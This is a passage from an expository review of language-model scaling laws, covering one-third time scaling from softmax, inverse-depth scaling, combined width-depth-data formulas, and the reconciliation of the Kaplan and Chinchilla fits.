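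Language models use cross-entropy instead of squared error, but when overlaps are small, the width-dependent part of cross-entropy is also proportional to the squared overlap. Liu and colleagues therefore expected the loss itself to fall as 1/width. They measured it on four text collections and fitted one shared power law in width, plus a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of model family and collection. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. In the Chinchilla models, the parameter count N grew as width to the power 2.52, so an α_N of 0.35 corresponds to a width exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

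These two numbers are weaker evidence than the overlaps, because wider models in these families are usually also deeper. Some of the improvement must come from the extra layers, and Liu and colleagues concede that they didn't know how the loss depends on depth. An exponent of 1 also arises in the variance-limited regime of Bahri and colleagues, where the loss falls as 1/width, but their argument applies to networks that are large relative to their data, and developers don't train language models that way. Tokens are also only a stand-in for the concepts a model represents, and nobody knows how many concepts there are or how often each occurs.

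### Training time and the softmax function

A language model produces a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits y_1, y_2, … into probabilities:

p_i = e^(y_i)/(e^(y_1) + e^(y_2) + …)

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. With two possible tokens, a gap of 4.6 gives the likelier one a probability of 99 percent, and a gap of 9.2 gives it 99.99 percent. A distribution is peaked if nearly all the probability falls on one or a few options, as it does after "Paris is the capital of". A network needs large logits to produce a peaked distribution.

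Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, argue that growing these logits makes training slow. Their toy model is a single matrix followed by a softmax. A fixed teacher matrix turns random inputs of 32 numbers into probabilities for 128 classes, and a student matrix, which starts at zero, learns to reproduce them. When the standard deviation of the teacher's logits, σ*, was small, the student's loss fell fast, roughly exponentially. When σ* was large, so that the teacher's distributions were peaked, the loss followed a power law in training time, and the exponent settled at a constant value as σ* increased.

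The exponent can be derived by assuming that the student already has the right pattern of logits and only their scale is too small. This is consistent with a visualisation of training, in which the student's vectors turned towards the teacher's early on and then mostly grew longer. The original derivation uses an expansion from statistical physics. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) gives a version that is easier to follow.

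For each input, take the gap between the two highest logits. It equals σ·g, where g depends on the input but does not change during training. If σ·g is much larger than 1, the student is already nearly certain of the answer, and what remains of its loss on that input is exponentially small. Almost all of the loss comes from inputs with g below about 1/σ. In varied data some inputs lie arbitrarily close to a tie, and the share with g below 1/σ is then proportional to 1/σ. The average loss is therefore

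L ∝ 1/σ

Gradient descent increases σ at a rate proportional to the steepness of this curve, which is 1/σ²:

dσ/dt ∝ 1/σ²

It follows that σ³ grows in proportion to t, so

σ ∝ t^(1/3) and L ∝ t^(−1/3)

Doubling the logits halves the loss but takes eight times the training time. Training time t is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, which is proportional to the number of steps if the learning rate is constant. The derivation requires varied data and peaked target distributions, but no particular spectrum or set of frequencies. It holds only while σ is large but far below σ*.

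In training runs with the best learning rate, the toy student's loss did fall as about t^(−1/3), while its logits grew with an exponent of 0.38. Liu and colleagues found the same loss exponent when they gave the inputs a power-law structure, when they added layers and when they trained a small network to classify MNIST digits. With weight decay, however, the loss went on falling as t^(−1/3) for a while after the logits stopped growing, which did not fit the derivation. They attribute this to vectors that were still turning towards the teacher's, but they can't yet explain why turning should give the same exponent as growing.

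*A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*, by a separate group (Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow, 2026), also analyses the single softmax. According to Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, it treats the problem more rigorously, including the noise in the gradients and the phase in which the student aligns with the teacher, but does not test the theory on language models.

### Evidence from training runs, and the role of attention

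The power law should appear in language models only if their next-token distributions are peaked enough. Liu and colleagues took Chinchilla's irreducible loss of 1.69 as an upper limit on the average uncertainty about the next token. Random logits would need a σ of at least 6.87 to produce distributions with so little uncertainty. For a vocabulary of this size, the power law should begin at a σ of around 4.55, so language is peaked enough if random logits are a reasonable stand-in for real ones.

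Liu and colleagues measured the loss of published copies of the Pythia models from many points during training. For each model, they subtracted a fitted constant for the loss that further training would not remove. The remaining loss fell with exponents close to 1/3 in the later part of training, and the curves for models of different sizes lay on top of one another. OLMo, another family with published training checkpoints, behaved similarly. But the logits again did not fit the explanation. If the output softmax was the bottleneck, they should have kept growing, but their spread grew roughly as t^(1/3) at first and then levelled off while the loss kept falling.

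In September 2026, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore proposed that the bottleneck lies in the network's attention layers. A transformer uses attention to bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each layer contains several attention heads. A head scores the earlier tokens, turns the scores (logits) into weights with a softmax, and adds up information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. To copy a particular name from a page of text, a head must put nearly all its weight on a single token, so it needs large logits too.

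Liu and colleagues' toy model has two softmax functions in sequence. The first chooses among eight internal transformations, and the second produces the output probabilities. The loss fell as t^(−1/3) whenever at least one softmax had to learn a peaked distribution, and much faster when neither did. This is because the argument from near-ties barely depends on the loss function. They prove that any smooth measure of error falls as 1/σ if it is zero only for a perfect match and its gradient stays bounded. The later layers of a network act as such a measure for a softmax in the middle.

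In the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, many heads in the later layers had very peaked attention weights, and near-ties were common enough for the derivation to apply. Late in training, the logits of some attention heads were still growing roughly as t^(1/3), but the output layer's logits were not.

Liu and colleagues also removed the output softmax from training by having a new model with 160 million parameters match the logits of an already trained one, using squared error. If the output softmax were the only cause of slow learning, the power law should have disappeared. But some attention logits kept growing at about the predicted rate, and the last part of the loss curve was consistent with t^(−1/3). This is good evidence against the earlier explanation. It supports the new one less strongly, because the experiment involved one small model and the exponent at the end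 of a loss curve depends on the constant subtracted from the loss.

### Depth and the averaging of errors

Each transformer layer adds an update to the internal vector it receives, rather than replacing the vector. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, distinguish three ways a network could use these updates. The layers could build on one another, with syntax in the early layers and meaning in later ones. They could move the vector along a smooth path, with smaller steps when there are more layers. Or they could all do much the same job, each with its own errors that partly cancel out.

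If layers build on one another, the effect of depth would probably depend on the data. The other two cases lead to power laws. In one, each of ℓ similar layers contributes 1/ℓ of the total update and makes an independent error proportional to 1/ℓ. The squares of independent errors add up, so the total squared error is proportional to ℓ·(1/ℓ)², or 1/ℓ. In the other, the layers follow a smooth path, and a straight step that covers 1/ℓ of the curve misses it by an amount proportional to 1/ℓ². If these misses are independent, the total squared error is proportional to ℓ·(1/ℓ²)², or 1/ℓ³. Liu and colleagues found exponents of about 1 and 3 in experiments with toy networks.

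They looked for signs of each case in Pythia by measuring the angle through which each layer turns the internal vector. In the model with 410 million parameters, the first and last layers turned it by nearly a right angle, and the layers between them turned it by small and similar amounts. This held for 99.6 percent of tokens. The other 0.4 percent, mostly the first tokens of documents, hardly changed in the middle layers. Across the Pythia models, the average turn in the middle layers shrank roughly as 1/depth. If layers built on one another, one would instead expect easy tokens to stop changing early and hard ones to continue, and deeper models to add new kinds of steps at the end.

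Small, even steps are compatible with both a smooth path and averaging. Neighbouring steps along a smooth path should point in similar directions, but the directions of successive updates in Pythia were only weakly related, which favours averaging.

The toy experiments show why we can't answer the question from the exponent alone. Liu and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer teacher network. The exponent was 1 when the teacher's layers had unrelated weights. When the layers all had the same weights, which made the teacher's path smooth, the exponent was near 1 early in training and rose to 3 only later. An exponent of 1 in a language model could therefore mean that its layers average out errors, or that it is still far from learning a smooth path.

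The language-model exponent comes from a fit to about 200 of the Chinchilla runs. The fit gave separate power-law exponents of 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The depth exponent has a wide margin of error, but it is well below 3.

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, propose that the softmax in attention leads networks to average across layers, even though this is an inefficient use of them. They gave small attention models a set of labeled inputs and a new input, and the task was to output the average label of the two labeled inputs most similar to the new one. Without a softmax, the models stopped improving after one or two layers. With it, the loss approached a floor at a rate close to 1/depth for every data spectrum they tried. The softmax lets each layer pick out the relevant inputs by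 itself and produce a complete but imperfect answer. The output averages these answers, which reduces the errors that differ between layers and leaves a floor made up of the errors they all share.

On an easier task, copying the label of the single most similar input, the models without a softmax followed a power law in depth whose exponent changed with the data spectrum. The models with a softmax solved the task in one layer. So the spectral account holds for one kind of network but fails for a slightly different kind on the same data. However, averaging was partly built into the main experiment, because all layers read the same fixed context, which makes the model equivalent to ℓ separate predictors whose outputs are averaged at the end. But Peng and colleagues saw similar signs of 1/depth scaling in versions closer to standard transformers.

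### One formula for width, depth and data

Liu and Gore add the three laws together:

L = E + c_w/w + c_ℓ/ℓ + c_t/t^(1/3)

where c_w, c_ℓ and c_t are coefficients. The sum is an assumption. A model with poor representations might also train more slowly, for example, which would add terms that depend on two resources at once. Liu and Gore expect such terms to be negligible in large, well-trained models.

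In a single pass over the text, D is proportional to t if the learning rate and the number of tokens per step are constant, so the last term can also be written as c_D/D^(1/3). In practice, developers who train on more data also tend to use more tokens per step, so D can grow slightly faster than t. The measured α_D would then be slightly below 1/3. (It also follows that, if this view is right, the number of steps limits training more than the supply of new text does.)

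The number of parameters is about 12·w²·ℓ, because each layer has about 12·w² of them. For a given N, the best shape balances width against depth. Making a model 1 percent wider lowers the width term by 1 percent, but to keep N the same it has to become about 2 percent shallower, which raises the depth term by 2 percent. At the optimum the gain equals the cost, so the width term must be twice the depth term:

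w/ℓ = c_w/(2·c_ℓ)

This ratio is the same for all sizes. A larger model should therefore grow equally in width and depth, so N is proportional to w³, and both terms fall as N^(−1/3). The result has the form of the Chinchilla formula with

α_N = 1/3 and α_D = 1/3

With these values, the earlier formula for the compute-optimal exponent gives α_C = 1/6, and N and D should each grow as the square root of C. Halving the reducible loss takes 64 times as much computation. At the optimum, the data, width and depth terms contribute to the reducible loss in the ratio 3:2:1.

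For the Chinchilla runs, Liu and Gore's coefficients are 381 for width, 2.98 for depth and 1,084 for data, with an irreducible loss of 1.785. The best ratio of width to depth is about 64, but any ratio from about 20 to 180 adds less than 5 percent to the reducible loss, which would explain why Kaplan and colleagues found that shape hardly mattered.

Applied to a model of Chinchilla's size with the best shape, the formula can be set beside the original one:

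| | Original Chinchilla formula | One-third formula |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.785 |
| Parameter term (width and depth), 70 billion parameters | 0.083 | 0.079 |
| Data term, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.163 | 0.097 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.96 |
| Total loss with ten times the parameters and tokens | 1.81 | 1.87 |

The two formulas predict almost the same total loss for a model of Chinchilla's size, but they give different values for the part that more data could remove. Over a limited range, a larger exponent with a higher irreducible loss is hard to distinguish from a smaller exponent with a lower one. The gap between the predictions more than doubles after a hundredfold increase in computation. Part of this gap may come from the poor fit of the original constants.

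### How strong the fits are

Liu and Gore compared the formula with Pythia, with the reconstructed Chinchilla runs and with Farseer, a set of models that another group trained to study scaling. In the main fits they fixed the exponents at their predicted values and adjusted only the coefficients. Such a fit shows that the data are compatible with the theory, but it doesn't test the exponents, so the fits with free exponents in their appendix are more informative:

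| | Pythia | Chinchilla | Farseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 8 models, 13 checkpoints each | 245 points | 404 points |
| Left out | first one or two checkpoints; the two smallest models when fitting width and depth | 10 points with the least data | 80 points with the highest loss |
| Free exponent for time or data | 0.31 to 0.37 (four models) | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |
| Free exponent for width | not given | 0.87 ± 0.06 | not measurable |
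| Free exponent for depth | not given | 0.97 ± 0.20 | not measurable |
| Free α_N | not given | not given | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Best ratio of width to depth | 37 ± 7 | 64 ± 6 | not measurable |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | 60 ± 38 | 36 ± 2 | 21.3 ± 0.5 |

The exponent for time or data is the best supported. It is close to 1/3 in three independently trained model families, and the comparison for Pythia uses training time directly.

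The evidence for the width and depth laws is weaker. For Pythia, Liu and Gore fitted three unknowns (the two coefficients and the irreducible loss) to six models, and each of the six values was an extrapolation to unlimited training. They acknowledge that the range of sizes is too narrow for a firm conclusion. In Farseer, width is exactly proportional to depth, so no fit can separate the two, and α_N, when fitted freely, is about three standard errors below 1/3. Only the Chinchilla runs test the two laws separately, and their width exponent is about two standard errors below 1.

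The choice of points can also change the fitted exponent by several times the stated uncertainty. The earlier fit to about 200 Chinchilla runs gave an α_D of 0.30 ± 0.01, while the fit to 235, using largely the same data, gave 0.34 ± 0.01. Dropping poorly trained models is reasonable because the theory concerns only large, well-trained ones. But Liu and Gore chose how many points to drop by minimising the uncertainty of the fixed-exponent fit, which favours removing points that the formula fits badly.

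The check of α_C is less independent than it looks. The best loss at each compute budget fits C^(−1/6) almost perfectly in both Chinchilla and Farseer, but Liu and Gore located these best losses with curves that assumed exponents of one third, and they also fixed the exponent of C at −1/6. They found that the best N grows as C^0.51 or C^0.52, which agrees with the theory, but Hoffmann and colleagues had already found values close to one half without using the theory.

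In the position paper *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore present their central claim as a hypothesis whose consequences are worth exploring "even before its full verification". They also accept that the data-based theories may describe an earlier stage of training, before the output distributions become peaked. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu (2026) calls the combined formula semi-empirical, because each term has a theoretical motivation but the choice to add them rests on heuristics and the precedent of earlier formulas.

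If the hypothesis is right, most changes to data, optimizer or architecture shift the coefficients, and a better exponent would require removing one of the bottlenecks. Liu and Gore expect that dividing a model into specialised parts, only some of which process each token, would not change the exponents. Layers that build on one another might do better, and Liu suggests the loss could then fall exponentially with depth. His most optimistic estimate for α_C is 1/2. With that exponent, halving the reducible loss would take 4 times the computation instead of 64 times.

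One toy model departs from the one-third law. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, found that when superposition is the bottleneck, the loss falls as a power of training time with an exponent of about 1, whatever the statistics of the data. Liu and Gore cite this as preliminary evidence that other sets of fixed exponents exist. Nobody has yet shown how to move a language model from one set of exponents to another.

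## Do the data or the model set the exponent?

The data-based theories attribute the exponents to the dimension of the data, the frequency of skills or the decay of correlations, so training on text with different statistics should change the slope of the loss curve. Liu and Gore's universality hypothesis attributes them to softmax, overlapping features and averaging across layers, so a new text should raise or lower the curve without changing its slope.

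The two sides disagree less about how changing the network affects the exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues consider it possible that many deep architectures share one exponent on a given dataset and differ only in their coefficients. If replacing one kind of transformer with another leaves the exponent unchanged, the result is consistent with both views, so experiments that change the data are more informative.

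### Random walks on graphs

Barkeshli and colleagues removed power laws from the data by using random walks on graphs. A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them, and a random walk starts at one node and keeps moving to a random neighbour. If each node counts as a token, the walk is a text in a very simple language, in which the next token depends only on the current one.

Their main graph had 8,192 nodes and 53,292 randomly placed edges. A node had 13 neighbours on average, and few nodes had many more or many fewer. The walk was equally likely to move to any neighbour. Correlations between tokens fade exponentially with distance in such a walk. Neither the token frequencies nor the correlations follow a power law.

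The researchers trained two-layer transformers of various widths on a single pass over such walks. For every N and D, they tried 14 learning rates with three random starting points each and kept the lowest loss. They then fitted a power law plus a constant. On average, α_N was 1.03 and α_D was 0.75. An exponential curve fitted worse, with about 7 times the squared error in N and 24 times in D. (Their overall factor of 50 to 100 for fits in D is only a rough guide, because the average errors in their separate experiments imply factors from 6 to almost 400.)

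Several data-based theories, read strictly, rule this result out. Hutter's model predicts an exponential curve when items are equally common. In the horizon theory, the loss falls because a model learns to use more distant tokens, but here only the last token carries any information. Barkeshli and colleagues add that sequences of discrete tokens have no obvious manifold for a network to cut into pieces.

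Results were similar on a graph of about the same size in which the number of neighbours per node follows a power law, though the fit in N was somewhat worse. The size of the graph mattered more. On a random graph with about 1,000 nodes, α_N was 0.67 and α_D was 0.68, so the exponents can depend on the data even when the data contain no power law.

Some kind of power law is less surprising here than it first seems, because the transition probabilities of a random walk form a table like the table of word pairs described in the first section. When such a table is filled in by counting, its excess loss falls as 1/D whatever the word frequencies. The transformers improved more slowly than counting does, with an exponent of 0.75 instead of 1, and this difference needs explaining. Barkeshli and colleagues suspect that single-pass training is partly responsible, because it ties the number of training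 steps to the amount of data. They also suggest that power laws might develop in the networks' internal activations, which they did not examine.

The experiment shows that the loss can follow a power law even when the data don't, but the data could still set the exponent for language. The graph has only about 100,000 transitions to learn, whereas real text keeps supplying rarer words, facts and constructions, whose frequencies may determine how fast the loss falls. Liu and colleagues point out that the random-graph experiments can't explain why the exponent for training time is so small in language models.

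### From word pairs to real text

In a second set of experiments, Barkeshli and colleagues built texts of increasing complexity. The simplest came from a table of word pairs that they counted in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They dropped pairs that occurred five times or fewer, which left 33 million different pairs. For the intermediate texts, they trained small transformers on the same web pages and let them generate new text. They then trained two-layer transformers on each text:

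| Training data | Estimated entropy, nats per token | α_N | α_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text, same settings | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Web text, other settings | 3.18 | 0.35 | 0.51 |

The entropy falls as the text becomes more structured. The runs in the first four rows used maximal update parameterization (μP), a set of rules for adjusting the starting weights and learning rates as width grows. The runs in the last row used the standard rules, a context of 100 tokens instead of 50, and larger batches.

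Barkeshli and colleagues describe a steady fall in α_N as the text becomes more complex, while α_D stays near 0.5. How steady the fall is depends on which web-text run ends the series. When all runs use the same settings, α_N stops falling at 0.50 and α_D drifts down to 0.41. The drift in α_D may be noise, because the fits for web text varied by about 0.09 between model sizes.

The drop in α_N from 0.98 to 0.55 is much larger and came from changing only the data, which is hard to reconcile with the universality view. These networks all had two layers, so only their width varied. The number of parameters grows in proportion to the width if most parameters are in the table of token vectors, and as the square of the width if most are in the layers. A loss that falls as 1/width would therefore give an α_N between one half and one, and the value would be the same for every text with the same vocabulary.

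Liu and Gore could reply that their theory concerns large, well-trained models with peaked predictions. Predictions for the word-pair text are far from peaked, since its entropy of 5.40 corresponds to more than 200 equally likely options. The last row of the table is harder to dismiss. Its α_N of 0.35 nearly matches Chinchilla's, but Liu and Gore derive an exponent of one third only for models that grow in width and depth together. These models had a fixed depth, so if 0.35 is right, it needs another explanation.

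### How uncertain the measured exponents are

The dispute is partly about whether exponents are equal, so it matters how accurately anyone can measure them. The largest known error is the one described in the first section, leaving out the irreducible loss. The slope of the total loss on logarithmic axes is not α but

α·(L − E)/L

which is the true exponent times the reducible share of the loss. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the losses of the Pythia models that Michaud and colleagues had used to estimate an exponent of 0.083. Including a constant nearly doubled the exponent and cut the squared error of the fit almost tenfold.

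A fit that includes a constant can still be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, a group at the research institute Epoch AI reconstructed 245 of Hoffmann and colleagues' losses from the dot colours in a published chart. They left out five outliers with very little data per parameter and obtained an α_D of 0.37 instead of 0.28, and an α_N of 0.35, each with a standard error of 0.02. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early because they averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, as one of their lead authors later confirmed. They had also rounded α_D from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens.

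The corrected fit gives an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's scale, which is the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used. Their published formula implied about 70.

The two fits predict almost the same losses because, as with the one-third formula, the differences between their constants largely cancel out over the measured range. The coefficient of the data term is 411 in the original fit and 2,085 in the new one, where its standard error is about 1,300. Yet at 100 billion tokens, the irreducible loss plus the data term comes to 2.00 nats in the original fit, before rounding, and 2.01 in the new one. An experiment to test whether the exponent or only the coefficient changed has to separate two quantities that are easily confused in a fit.

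There may be no single value of α_D. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla losses separately for each model size, α_D ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, with an average of 0.41. The separate curves fitted about six times better than the joint formula, though extra free constants always improve a fit. The fitted constants also changed noticeably with the range of data included.

### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

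Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, and Hoffmann and colleagues found about C^0.50. The explanation turns out to involve no difference in the laws themselves. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, copied Kaplan's procedure with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and then corrected it step by step. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text:

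| Procedure | Best N grows as |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's procedure | C^0.84 |
| Also count the computation in the output layer | C^0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup | C^0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run | C^0.57 |
| Tune the batch size and optimizer for each model size, without decay | C^0.50 |

The baseline for the first row is the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues found before they corrected for batch size. Ignoring the output layer, which computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, understates the computation by about 10 percent in the largest models and 90 percent in the smallest. During warmup, the learning rate rises to its full value. Kaplan's group used the same long warmup for every model, so small models needed extra tokens to get through it. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run made little difference, although Hoffmann and colleagues had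 thought that failing to do so was the main cause of the discrepancy.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute most of the disagreement between the two laws to how Kaplan's group counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which store a vector for each token and make up much of a small model. By Pearce and Song's formula, a model with 1 million non-embedding parameters has 5.7 million in total, and one with 100 million has 122 million, so the total grows by a factor of only about 21 while the non-embedding count grows by a factor of 100.

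Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate training curves for models in Kaplan's size range. When they left embeddings out of the parameter count, as Kaplan had, the best model size N for a compute budget C grew as C^0.74 or C^0.78, depending on which constants they used in the formula. They also trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded the embeddings. Barkeshli and colleagues saw almost the same contrast in their two-layer models.

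Pearce and Song explain the difference in the compute exponent in a similar way. Kaplan's loss fell as C^(−0.057) before the batch-size correction, whereas the refitted Chinchilla formula gives an α_C of 0.178. Kaplan's way of counting parameters and use of small models account for part of this gap, and the constant missing from Kaplan's formula accounts for more.

These corrections matter for the larger dispute because a change that helps small models more than large ones changes the slope of the fitted line. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, the shorter warmup and the tuned optimizer lowered the loss substantially at small scales but only slightly at large ones. Someone who compared the tuned and untuned runs could conclude that tuning had made the exponent worse. Learning-rate decay, by contrast, kept lowering the loss at the larger scales too.

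Barkeshli and colleagues take the worry further, suggesting that the power law in N might disappear if researchers could find the best training method for each model size. Small models often fail because training doesn't find a good solution, even though they have enough parameters to represent one.

### Changing the data, the optimizer or the architecture

The most ambitious claim about data is that selecting it carefully can produce better than power-law scaling. Cagnetta and colleagues report that Sorscher and colleagues (2022) achieved this in both theory and practice through data curation. The result goes beyond a change of coefficient, but it need not contradict the universality view. If the selection becomes stricter as the supply of data grows, larger training runs also use better data, and the curve no longer measures the effect of adding more of the same data.

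The evidence from language models is less clear. *Chinchilla Scaling* cites a finding by Bi and colleagues (2024) that developers should use fewer tokens per parameter when the text is of higher quality, while still increasing N and D roughly in proportion. Liu and Gore's formula can accommodate this with a change in coefficients alone, because the best ratio is

D/N = (c_D/c_N)³

where c_N is the combined coefficient for width and depth. But the exponent did seem to move when Cagnetta and colleagues switched from children's stories to encyclopedia articles. It fell from about 0.19 to 0.14, as they had predicted, though they fitted both values without a constant. On the other side, Liu and Gore found time or data exponents of 0.31 to 0.37 in three model families with different training data. Two of these families, Pythia and Chinchilla, learned from broad mixtures of text. If such mixtures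 have similar statistics, the data-based theories also predict similar exponents.

The best-known case among optimizers is Muon, a newer alternative to Adam. Liu and Gore cite results in which Muon appears to speed up training by a constant factor while leaving the exponent similar. A constant speedup changes only the coefficient. For example, if an optimizer halves the computation needed to reach any given loss, the whole curve shifts sideways by a factor of two, and with an α_C of 1/6, the reducible loss at a fixed budget falls by 11 percent.

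According to Liu and Gore, batch size should also affect only the coefficient. At a fixed learning rate, doubling the tokens per step halves the number of steps for the same text, which raises c_D by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 26 percent. They suggest that Pythia's large batches may partly explain why it needs so many tokens per parameter. The optimizer did change the exponent in the toy experiments on competing skills, but nobody has shown this in a language model.

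The evidence on whether architecture affects the exponent is mixed. In the artificial grammar described earlier, convolutional networks had twice the data exponent of transformers, so an architecture can change the exponent when its structure suits the data. On real text, Barkeshli and colleagues found almost the same α_N in two-layer and four-layer transformers, 0.50 and 0.51, and the two models' α_D differed by less than the scatter between fits.

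They also suggest that μP uses parameters more efficiently, because α_N rose from 0.35 without it to 0.50 with it, but the context length and batch size differed too. The data exponent fell from 0.51 without μP to 0.41 with it. Together, these values give a compute-optimal exponent α_C of 0.21 without μP and 0.22 with it, so even if the shift is real, loss would fall only slightly faster with compute.

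Liu and Gore expect both models divided into specialised parts and looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, to change only the coefficients. These are predictions, and a convincing test would require tuned runs over a wide range of sizes for each design.

### The proposal that both sides are right at different times

Liu and Gore suggest that the data-based theories describe an earlier stage of training, when a model still spreads its probability over many tokens. Because softmax is almost linear at that stage, they argue, the exponent depends on the data. Once the predictions become peaked, the one-third law applies. On this account, the horizon theory's exponents of 0.14 and 0.19 belong to the early stage. The earliest Pythia checkpoints don't follow the one-third law, which is consistent with Liu and Gore's suggestion.

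The order of the stages is a problem for the proposal. When two sources of error add up, the one that shrinks more slowly eventually makes up most of the total. If one part of the loss falls as D^(−0.185) and an initially equal part falls as D^(−1/3), a thousandfold increase in data reduces the first to 28 percent of its original size and the second to 10 percent. The measured exponent would start between the two values and fall towards 0.185, but Liu and Gore's proposal requires it to rise.

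Their account works only if the data-dependent error stops mattering once predictions become peaked. The horizon theory gives no reason to expect that, because a transformer can't use a correlation that is undetectable in its training data, however peaked its predictions are.

The two sides also mean different things by "early". Liu and Gore mean that a model has taken few training steps. Cagnetta and colleagues instead varied the amount of text and trained on each dataset for several passes. A model that has gone over a small dataset many times has seen little text but may have very peaked predictions.

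Some of the disagreement may come from leaving out the constant for irreducible loss, which lowers both the horizon theory's predicted exponents and the measured ones. Without the constant, an exponent of one third appears as 0.185 when the reducible loss is 55 percent of the total. With it, the two theories might predict similar exponents for ordinary text, in which case matching the exponent of one such corpus would not tell them apart.

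### An experiment that could decide

The cleanest test would use artificial text, because its irreducible loss is easy to determine. If a model generated the text, the irreducible loss is the average of −ln p over the tokens, where p is the probability the generator assigned to each token it produced. Barkeshli and colleagues estimated the entropy of their generated texts from fitted curves, but calculating it directly would remove the need to fit this troublesome constant.

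An experimenter would need two texts with equally peaked next-token distributions but very different correlations, so that the horizon theory predicts an α_D of, say, 0.15 for one and 0.5 for the other. Artificial grammars could supply such texts, since their designer can set γ and β independently. The experimenter would then train the same type of transformer on each text, with enough parameters that N is not the bottleneck, and tune each run separately. Repeating the data would allow the number of training steps and the amount of distinct text to vary independently. Measuring the spread of the logits in the output and attention layers would show when the predictions had become peaked.

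If Liu and Gore are right, the number of training steps should matter most once there is enough distinct text, and a hundredfold increase in steps should cut the reducible loss to about 22 percent of its starting value on both texts. The horizon theory predicts that extra passes will soon stop helping, and that a hundredfold increase in distinct text will cut the reducible loss to 50 percent on one text and 10 percent on the other. These differences are much larger than the errors that have muddled the fits to real text.

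The two-stage proposal predicts that the slopes on the two texts will differ at first and then match once the logits show that predictions have become peaked. If both bottlenecks instead operate throughout training, the slower one should determine the exponent on each text when steps and distinct text grow together. The exponent would then settle near 0.15 on the first text and near one third on the second.

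## Where should the power law end?

A power law can't describe the total loss forever, because no model can get below the irreducible loss, E. A loss curve can flatten for three reasons. First, the loss may be approaching E, in which case the reducible loss still falls along the same power law but has become a small part of the total. Second, the loss may be approaching a floor set by a resource that has stopped growing, such as the supply of new text, and more of that resource would restore the trend. Third, the exponent may have dropped, in which case neither a better estimate of E nor more of a scarce resource would restore the old slope.

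On a chart of the total loss, all three look like a line that flattens out. To tell them apart, one has to subtract E, then increase the resource that may be limiting performance and see whether the flattening goes away. Both steps are hard, because nobody knows E accurately and the second may require more text than people have written.

### Kaplan's crossing point

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws could not all hold at large scale. Their recommended allocation puts most additional computation, C, into parameters, so the amount of text used in a single pass, D, grows only as C^0.26. Their law for limited data, with an exponent of 0.095, gives the lowest loss that any model can reach when trained on that much text. This bound falls as C^(−0.26 × 0.095), or about C^(−0.025). The law for computation falls as C^(−0.050), so it eventually predicts a loss below the bound.

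They found the same conflict in their results on overfitting. To avoid overfitting as models grow, the dataset size D has to grow with compute C as C^0.54, but in compute-efficient training it grows only as C^0.26. Taken literally, their laws imply that a model trained this way would eventually overfit even if it never saw the same text twice.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimates that its laws for compute and data cross at about 10^4 petaflop-days, 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and 1.7 nats per token, and warns that these numbers could be off by a factor of ten either way. The warning is justified, because the paper contains two slightly different fits for how much data efficient training uses. The laws cross at about 10^4 petaflop-days and 1.7 nats per token with one fit, and at about 10^5 petaflop-days and 1.5 nats per token with the other.

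The most obvious reading was that the laws break down at or before the crossing. Kaplan and colleagues also made the bolder conjecture that a model at this point would have extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the irreducible loss. In 2020, they thought the crossing was many orders of magnitude away. Training Chinchilla two years later took 5.9 × 10^23 operations, or about 6,800 petaflop-days, which is close to the crossing.

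Chinchilla also removed the reason for expecting a crossing. If parameters and data grow in proportion, D grows as C^0.5, and Kaplan's bound falls as C^(−0.0475), almost as fast as the compute law. With 20 tokens per parameter, the two lines would meet at around 10^37 petaflop-days, too distant to be meaningful. In 2020, the contradiction could be read either as a forecast that progress would stop or as a sign that one of the fits was wrong. The second reading turned out to be correct, because the contradiction came from a mistaken allocation of compute between parameters and data and was not evidence about language.

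Chinchilla's fitted E of 1.69 is almost the same as Kaplan's 1.7, but the agreement is probably a coincidence. The two groups used different text and split it into tokens differently. The numbers also mean different things. Kaplan's 1.7 was the predicted loss of a model with a trillion parameters, while Chinchilla's 1.69 is a loss that no finite model reaches.

### How well anyone knows the irreducible loss

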